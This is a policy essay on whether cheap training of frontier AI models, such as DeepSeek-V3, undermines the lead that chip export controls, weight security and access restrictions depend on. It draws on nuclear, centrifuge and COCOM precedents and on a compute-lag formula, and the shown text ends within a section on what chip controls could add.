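# Does cheap training of frontier AI models erode the technological lead that nonproliferation relies on?

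## What AI nonproliferation is and why it assumes a lead

AI nonproliferation is the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities, such as expert help with hacking a power grid or engineering a virus, from spreading to people and governments who would misuse them. Its advocates mostly assume that a few American companies reach each new capability first and have it to themselves for a while. They had reason to check that assumption in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard tests. Anyone could download the model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million.

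The following month DeepSeek released a free chatbot app, and American technology stocks fell sharply. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected reactions from fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and noted that some observers now thought US export controls on advanced chips were ineffective or even counterproductive. Others replied that DeepSeek might have used more chips and money than it admitted.

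The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because nobody had settled what the controls were supposed to achieve. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the controls' goal. A control can fail at one purpose and work at another, so judging how a $6 million training run affected the controls requires considering each purpose separately.

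### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The first developer to reach a capability is the *leader*, one that reaches it later is a *follower*, and the time between them is the *lag*.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The *final training run* is the single run that produces the released model, and a developer that quotes one dollar figure for a model usually means the price of this run. The technical report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the usual way to calculate it, which is to multiply the hours the chips worked by a market rental price. DeepSeek did this at an assumed $2 per chip-hour and said that the total left out earlier research and experiments.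 Such experiments are routine. For example, the Olmo 3 team chose one setting for one late stage of training by running four versions side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

The *weights* of a model are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both models can come from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gained some of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1.

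### Three levers

The word "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy, which relies on a physical bottleneck. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that AI has no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known. Advocates of AI nonproliferation therefore combine several controls. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, credits the clearest statement of the strategy to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights, and building safeguards into the models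 people can use.

In AI policy, nonproliferation typically means controlling chips, for instance through export rules, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium in nuclear nonproliferation. Training a frontier model can take a cluster of hundreds of thousands of leading chips, and a government might notice where that many go. The controls are meant to delay developers in rival states, above all China, in assembling such a cluster. As Toner says, the same rules are useless against a small group with eight chips in a basement.

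A second lever restricts access to model weights and know-how. A thief who copies a finished model's weights avoids the cost of training, so leading companies use security to try to delay those capable of theft, namely intelligence services and perhaps the best criminal groups. Know-how means the algorithms and data recipes. Keeping these secret delays every follower, including those who would not steal, because they must rediscover them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that the leading organisations secure both weights and know-how. Outsiders would then learn mainly what the open-source community knows, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Companies already keep many such secrets for commercial reasons. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and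 algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 four years later. This lever works only while the owner wants to keep the secret, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

The third lever is access to models. A developer can keep a model closed, train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. It can also withhold a model from the public entirely, or give it to defenders first. These measures are aimed mainly at people who could neither build nor steal a frontier model, many of whom can get ordinary commercial access. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, notes that a few hundred dollars buys the use of models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Price therefore does little to prevent misuse of models on general sale, and prevention depends on the safeguards. Restricting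 access also hampers distillation, because followers need a model's outputs to train on. Governments have begun to treat access to models as a matter of national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that this focuses attention on closed models at the expense of human skill, supporting software and infrastructure.

How long any of these measures delays somebody depends on what other routes that person has. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model around this point. A state agency that cannot get a withheld model may develop its own, steal the weights, distil a hosted version, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Give each route a rate λ at which it succeeds. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the expected wait is

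1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …).

In Commey's baseline, the sophisticated adversary has a total rate of 0.95 a year and so waits about 1.05 years. Ordinary defenders, such as independent software maintainers, have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. These values are assumptions that nobody has measured, but whatever the values, closing one route removes only that route's term from the total. If chip controls cut the adversary's rate by 0.30, its wait would grow from about a year to about a year and a half, and the other routes would stay open.

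The model also implies that withholding an AI system gives adversaries a head start over the defenders it was meant to protect, if adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey notes that this alone does not make release the better policy, because release also arms opportunists. Withholding delays opportunists the most because they have hardly any other way to get the same capabilities.

Nonproliferation assumes a lead because securing model weights and limiting access protect something that the leader has and others lack. Once a follower publishes an equally capable model, restricting the leader's model no longer prevents misuse, so withholding it can delay misuse for at most as long as the follower lags behind. Chip controls are meant to lengthen that lag.

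### A fixed danger and a relative lead

A government might want to keep terrorists from getting a model that could guide a novice through making smallpox. That danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If terrorists got such a model in 2030, the public would be little safer because leading companies had far better models by then, unless those models helped with vaccines or detection. Toner calls this a fixed-capability target and contrasts it with a frontier target, where the concern is whoever has the most advanced systems at the time.

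A government that wants to outmatch or deter a rival state cares instead about its relative position, which can stay the same even as both sides improve.

Falling costs act on these two aims in different ways, and Pilz and colleagues give a simple formalism that shows why. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

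Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the leader too.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous capability takes a $900 million training run today, and each year a dollar buys three times as much *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data that use it. The capability then costs $300 million after one year, $100 million after two and less than $4 million after five. A follower with $100 million to spend reaches it in two years, and a rich criminal organisation might reach it in five. But if the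 leader keeps spending $900 million and the follower $100 million, the leader has nine times the follower's effective compute throughout. Falling costs could therefore put the capability in criminals' hands within about five years, even though the leader stays as far ahead of the follower as before.

Faster efficiency gains would shorten the follower's lag even if the leader kept the same compute advantage. If effective compute per dollar grew ninefold a year, a follower with one-ninth of the leader's compute would be only one year behind. The example also assumes that both sides get the same efficiency gains and that additional compute remains useful to the leader, neither of which is guaranteed.

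In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study from the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic argument to reach the first half of this result. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, so there are more to watch. Controls can therefore weaken even if no government changes its policy.

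The distinction is imperfect, because reaching a fixed level can sometimes settle a contest between states. In *A Cold War Model for AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) recall that the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the quality of American bombs mattered much less than both sides' ability to destroy cities. Hendrycks and Schmidt expect states to threaten sabotage when a rival nears superintelligence, a proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). There may also be a threshold past which a lead becomes self-reinforcing. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes how capability, deployment and reinvestment could reinforce one another until followers have almost no way to catch up. In that case, a lead of months at the right moment could matter more than a lead of years at another time.

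The two aims can call for different partners. Someone who wants to outmatch China will treat it as the adversary, whereas Chan asks how the United States and China might work together to address misuse by non-state actors, which threatens both countries.

### Copying an old frontier and reaching a new one

"Cheap training" can also mean either matching existing models cheaply or surpassing them cheaply. DeepSeek-V3 matched models that were already on sale. A developer trying to catch up knows that the goal is achievable, can read what others have published, and can often distil from a stronger model. Michael Horowitz, one of the fellows in Froman's collection, noted that DeepSeek could build on open models and on the outputs of closed ones. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to learn from and must pay for the ideas that fail.

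Matching an existing model has become cheaper, while training a frontier model has become more expensive. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing at cloud prices, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues collect. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported that it could get the same performance for a tenth of that. Within about three years of GPT-3, the frontier had moved on to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million, more than twenty times the GPT-3 figure.

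Cheap copying makes it harder to keep a fixed level of dangerous capability away from criminals, because they need only the copy. It is much weaker evidence that the leading developers will soon lose their lead. To overtake them, a follower would have to reach a *new* frontier cheaply, using methods that the leaders could not adopt with their larger budgets. DeepSeek published its methods, so the leaders could read them too.

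### Three views

Some argue that cheap training ends the lead. In their view, if followers can match the leaders for a small fraction of the money, AI is "a commodity without a moat" and controls on it are a mistake. The quoted phrase comes from Rush Doshi's summary of this camp in Froman's collection.

Pilz and colleagues argue that computing power preserves the lead because efficiency gains also benefit whoever has the most compute. In their view, the largest investors keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

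Toner, Sytsma, and Kapoor and Narayanan all argue, with different emphases, that a lead only provides time to prepare. Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. They all want governments to use this time to build defences.

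## The view that cheap training ends the lead

People who think cheap training ends the lead reason roughly as follows:

1. Developers publish their methods, or rivals work them out.
2. Better methods get more performance from each dollar of computing.
3. The cost of training a model with any given capability therefore falls.
4. As the cost falls, more companies and governments can pay it.
5. Sooner or later one of them publishes its weights, and nobody else has to train anything.

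Publishing the weights does the most harm to nonproliferation. In the hypothetical case of the $900 million capability, costs fell enough for the follower to afford it after two years and a rich criminal organisation after five. If the follower publishes its weights, the criminals also have the capability after two years. Whatever their own budget, they only have to wait until the first developer willing to publish has built it.

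*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get round a published model's safeguards by training it a little further. Export law has also done little to restrict published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and some closed models' weights, but exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that this left most open development outside the controls. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May.

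### Who holds this view

The boldest version of this view appeared in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian politics, in the month DeepSeek released R1. *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* reported that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a range of mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks at 2 percent of the price. It concluded that no lab could keep a "real, enduring technological advantage", and quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "moats created by closed source are temporary". It also predicted that smaller companies and middle powers would join in, using the training methods DeepSeek had shared.

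The price comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company's prices may have little to do with what it spent on training. A lead also persists when rivals catch up within months, because a lab that is always six months ahead has each new capability to itself for six months.

Tobias Feakin argued in RUSI's *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025), mainly on the basis of DeepSeek's efficiency, that cutting-edge AI no longer depended exclusively on advanced chips and huge amounts of computing, and that this eroded American leverage. Feakin also mentioned reports that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and accepted that the United States kept an edge in fundamental research. If the reports were right, DeepSeek saved money partly because an expensive American model already existed. Feakin also suggested that controls might have to cover weaker chips, which would be pointless if chips no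 longer mattered.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips cannot be a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt by becoming more efficient and smugglers reportedly move chips through third countries. The London foreign-policy institute still accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing and expects them to remain "a key tool". It proposes simultaneous limits on how much compute people can use for training, what queries they can run on a model, and who can reach frontier systems through the cloud. Limits on queries would not affect someone running an open-weight model on their own machines, so they would work only if the most dangerous models stay closed.

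Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) are much more hostile to controls. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, published on the website Lawfare, they call it a "fallacy" that denial keeps the United States ahead. They argue that the gap with China narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. They also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

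The traffic figures show what customers choose, and customers often choose a cheaper model over a better one. The narrowing gap is more relevant, but nobody knows how much faster it would have narrowed without the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument about incentives is stronger. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners its two most capable models. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as available across borders. The department later reversed its order, but foreign customers had learned that they could suddenly lose access to American models.

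*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an August 2026 article in the online journal Just Security, makes the narrower claim that export controls still delay rivals and impose costs on them, but can no longer "determine who leads in artificial intelligence". Its evidence is the spread of open weights. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article acknowledges that downloads are not the same as products or revenue. It mainly warns that if Washington restricts American open-weight models, the world will build on Chinese ones.

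Chinese state media have made the same case more enthusiastically. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that briefly led a popular ranking for web programming. Zhang (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, as saying that "technological monopoly is increasingly difficult to sustain". The Chinese government would like Washington to believe this whether or not it is true, so the quotation is better evidence of China's public position than of the state of the technology.

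### Does scarcity help followers?

Several of these writers think the chip controls backfired. According to The Diplomat, DeepSeek had to use Nvidia's H800, a weakened chip that complied with American export rules, so it turned to techniques that save computation. These included mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that denying China chips may itself have hastened the loss of the American lead, because it forced China to build cheaper technology, which it then gave away. They also report that after Washington allowed some exports of Nvidia's better H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it in order to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing seems willing to accept some scarcity while it works toward independence.

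The shortage of chips probably made Chinese engineers more efficient. It is less likely to have left them better off, since a lab with more chips could have used the same techniques to train a larger model. Feakin observed at RUSI that American labs were already studying DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek also used American chips, so its success is little evidence of what it could have done without them.

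### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It controlled a scarce physical input about as completely as anyone could, but still lost its monopoly sooner than almost all Americans expected.

Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who put less weight on industrial obstacles, estimated five years from 1946. President Truman thought the Soviets would never succeed, according to the security journal War on the Rocks.

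In July 1948 the CIA's best guess for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, and it repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, blames the error partly on the analysts' confidence that the Soviets were being denied what they needed. The analysts knew the Soviets lacked high-grade ore, and they assumed that export restrictions on equipment were working. A source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, when American industry made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts instead trusted their estimate of Soviet ore, which came from pre-war geological surveys, and concluded that a programme of that size was impossible.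 Anyone who infers a rival's progress in AI from the number of chips it is supposed to own could make the same mistake.

The Soviet bomb was expensive, however. Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage and the ruined economy did slow the project, as Groves had predicted. But Groves had not accounted for Stalin's ability to impose the cost on an impoverished population and strip Central and Eastern Europe of industrial plant. The Soviets also had spies inside the Manhattan Project and knew that a bomb would work. Even so, they took longer than the Americans' three and a half years, and no country since has been faster. The episode is a good reason to doubt that denial will stop a superpower willing to spend almost anything, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a technology becomes cheap enough for everyone else.

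### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge is a closer match, because it made enriching uranium far cheaper. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the centrifuge has made supply controls inadequate. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014. Milan (2025) reproduces Kemp's comparison in *Progress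 in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

American officials expected this. In 1954 they stopped a German firm from selling three centrifuges to Brazil. In a 1960 study, the contractor Union Carbide concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years, and a country with little industry, given outside help, about eight. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which published the study, also reports that a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people mastered the technology within 15 months.

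In 1964, Union Carbide raised its estimate for an advanced industrial country to eight years, or five if the country had some knowledge of American work. By that estimate, know-how would save three years. Such savings are why the publication of methods matters so much to the erosion argument, and why the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed around 1960 to keep their centrifuge research secret. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying". *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) dates the failure of secrecy to the mid-1970s, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose network later supplied Iran, stole the designs.

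States did not need to steal technology to build enrichment plants. Thirteen of the twenty that built them did so without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a reply to Kemp by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kemp's explanation, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), is that the technology needed for a bomb has "remained static" while countries' own abilities have grown.

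The same process applies to any fixed level of AI capability, but not to rivalry between states, because the level a state needs to compete keeps rising. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. Centrifuges are therefore good evidence that a dangerous capability will eventually spread, but they don't help much in predicting who will have the best AI in the meantime.

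Kemp does not want to abolish controls. As Jenkins explains, Kemp accepts that controls force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time fixing problems, and that they can keep states from obtaining high-performance centrifuges.

### Why so few states built the bomb

If nuclear weapons technology is within reach of nearly every state, the erosion argument implies that there should be dozens of nuclear powers, but there are nine. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, attributes the low number to a robust nonproliferation regime.

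In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp observed that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of a weapon, for reasons that had little to do with technology. Many had valuable economic and security ties with the United States that building a weapon would have put at risk, and most had signed the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty. By Jenkins's count, only nine countries are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty, and all but two gave it up well short of a bomb. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) likewise reports that, over five decades, states with the technology to make bomb fuel have tended to delay building a weapon or to forgo it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that civilian nuclear programmes increase a state's technical capacity but also have political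 effects that make a bomb less likely.

A technique for making a weapon can spread without the weapon itself spreading. The same is true of AI, up to a point. A person with a model that can help make a virus still has to want to make one, and very few people do.

But restraint by developers gives much less protection. A state that wanted enriched uranium generally had to build a plant, so every government that abstained kept the number of nuclear powers down. With open weights, one developer can supply everyone even if ninety-nine others abstain. Developers also have commercial reasons to spread their models, and no treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds their governments.

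Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can also be copied, so one country's use of them does not leave less for another. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them.

Anyone who copies the weights still needs computers that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Even Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because, according to the Global Times, two days of demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. But a small group would run the model only for its own use and can rent the machines, so running a published model is much easier for it than training one.

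### COCOM

Chip controls have a closer precedent than the nuclear regime. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, draws three lessons from it. The list of controlled goods kept growing, which made the controls harder to enforce. The Soviets got much of the technology anyway. The controls also caused quarrels among the allies.

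By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, including about sixty near Silicon Valley and a hundred in Tokyo. The Soviets also bought technology. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold them computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed when it learned that French firms were already selling similar equipment. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

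The controls also spread to goods that nobody could realistically withhold. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that, as *The Economist* put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". According to the study, controls are spreading in the same way today. Biden officials promised a "high fence" around a "small yard" of critical technologies, but in October 2023 they extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 they added advanced memory chips.

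COCOM's record does not prove that export controls are useless. Even the reduced lead of 4–6 years is about as long as the atomic monopoly lasted. Philip Hanson, whose history of Soviet technology acquisition the study treats as authoritative, judged that the embargo "probably" did constrain Soviet military power. The size of the effect is very uncertain. In 1978 the official who directed the Pentagon's export controls put the American lead in electronics at two to five years, far below the later Pentagon figure for the same decade. The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from the failings of the Soviet economy, according to the study.

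Those failings matter for the comparison with China. Soviet industry was bad at using what it acquired. Managers at one chemical plant made a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times anticlockwise. Copying also kept the Soviets behind, because by the time their engineers had reproduced a Western factory, Western technology had advanced. This counts against the view that cheap copying ends a lead.

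*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is different because its firms absorb foreign technology and improve on it. Its example is Huawei. Commentators called the telecommunications company "crippled" after American sanctions, but it went on to develop its own operating system. The paper also argues that a rival can be dangerous without catching up. Soviet technology trailed America's from the 1970s on, but the Soviet Union remained a serious military threat.

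## The view that computing power preserves the lead

Soviet engineers who copied a Western factory stayed behind because Western industry kept improving while they worked. People who think computing power preserves the lead expect followers in AI to stay behind for the same reason. A follower may match last year's best model for a small fraction of its cost, but the leader can apply the same cheaper methods to far more chips and build something better.

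Pilz and colleagues developed this argument in 2023. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Dario Amodei used a version of it to defend chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he has a stake in the controls, but readers can check his reasoning.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues attribute falling training costs to cheaper chips and better algorithms. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the number of operations needed to reach a given accuracy about every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. Together, the two gains multiplied the training a dollar could buy by about 3.6 each year. Actual costs fell at a similar rate. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy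 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Every gain in training efficiency has an access effect, which makes existing capabilities cheaper, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get more capability for the same money. People shocked by DeepSeek's $6 million training run had mostly noticed the access effect.

In Pilz and colleagues' model, the largest investors get a new capability first and smaller developers get it later, as in the hypothetical case of the $900 million capability. If the capability is dangerous, governments therefore know whom to watch at first, but the model includes nothing that would stop it from spreading. Pilz and colleagues' main disagreement with those who think cheap training ends the lead is over who reaches the next capability first.

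The model makes the simplifying assumptions that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone shares the efficiency gains equally, and that nobody uses an AI model somebody else trained. Holding spending constant understates the lead, because leaders have raised their spending faster than anyone else. Followers can also download published weights or steal unpublished ones, so ignoring other developers' models overstates the lead. The assumption of equal sharing could bias the estimate in either direction.

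### Where the savings go

Amodei calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier". If a model that can solve 40 percent of some set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, a twofold multiplier cuts that cost to $5 million. According to Amodei, companies then spend at least as much as before and train a smarter model, because smarter models are worth so much more.

The research group Epoch AI made the same prediction in early 2025, in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. Later spending is consistent with it. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that money pays for serving customers rather than for training, but the increase is still hard to reconcile with the idea that efficient methods would leave AI companies needing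 fewer chips.

On this view, DeepSeek-V3 was an ordinary step in a long decline in costs. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about twofold worse than American models from the year before. A model like that should cost about an eighth as much as those models, even without a breakthrough. *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, an early 2025 article in Just Security, reached the same conclusion by extending past trends. It estimated that a final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should by then cost about $3 million, which is less than DeepSeek reported spending.

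Both calculations are rough, and Amodei would not say exactly what Anthropic's own model had cost. They are also less reassuring than presented, because if $3 million was the normal price of GPT-4's abilities two years after its release, the normal price of any dangerous ability will fall just as quickly.

One of Amodei's predictions has not held up well. He argued that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 because training models to reason was so new that a small amount of spending still produced large gains. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models for now, but this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Spending did rise, yet by 2026 the best open-weight models were only four months behind closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI.

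The best statistical evidence for the compute view comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper estimates how far the scores of 809 language models on a broad exam, MMLU-Pro, depended on training compute, methods shared across the field, and each developer's own techniques. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

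Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. This matches what Pilz and colleagues predicted, that better methods would spread existing capabilities while developers would use more compute to reach new ones.

The frontier figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from breaking down the scores of just two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores.

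### How long a compute advantage lasts

Suppose the leader always has R times the follower's effective compute, and both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. To reach the leader's present position, the follower has to grow R-fold. In *t* years it grows by Gᵗ, so it arrives when Gᵗ = R. Solving for *t* gives

lag = ln R / ln G years.

For example, if the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, and efficiency triples each year while both budgets stay constant, then R is 10, G is 3, and the lag is about 25 months. If both sides also triple their budgets each year, G rises to 9 and the lag falls to about 13 months, even though the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. If copying the leader then cuts the compute the follower needs by a further factor of four, R drops to 2.5 and the lag to about five months.

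The tenfold advantage is realistic for some pairs of companies. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The fourfold saving is a guess, though Ho also thinks the saving from copying is probably several-fold.

The growth rates in the example are, if anything, too low. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar is rising about 1.5-fold a year.

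The rate of software progress is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and the usual methods of estimating progress assume that every developer's software is equally good.

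Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The second measure is closer to what a follower cares about. But it may already include some of the savings from copying, in which case applying a further fourfold reduction for it would count those savings twice.

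Multiplying the fivefold growth in compute by Ho's range for software gives the last three rows of this table.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (G) | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (round number, efficiency only) | 25 months | 10 months |
| 9× (round number, budgets tripling too) | 13 months | 5 months |
| 10× (compute 5×, software 2×) | 12 months | 5 months |
| 50× (compute 5×, software 10×) | 7 months | 3 months |
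| 250× (compute 5×, software 50×) | 5 months | 2 months |

A large and constant advantage in compute can therefore give only a short lead in time. The follower never catches up overall, but at the published rates it matches each new capability within a year. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. That is about the lag a tenfold compute advantage would produce, so the finding is not evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

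Increasing the leader's compute advantage extends its lead only slightly. At ninefold growth a year, going from ten times the follower's compute to twenty times adds less than four months. Keeping the follower three years behind would take 729 times the follower's compute.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because models can improve a lot in a few months when the field is moving fast. That gap in ability may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. But if the goal is for hospitals to fix their software before criminals get a hacking model, the lag has to be long enough for hospitals to finish the work.

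### What chip controls could add

The formula assumes that both sides grow equally fast. Controls that only raise the price of the follower's chips don't change its growth rate, so they lengthen the lag once, by a few months. Controls that stop its stock of computing from growing would lengthen the lag far more. Suppose the leader's effective compute keeps growing ninefold a year, while the follower's grows only threefold, from efficiency gains alone. The lag then starts at 25 months and lengthens by a year every year.

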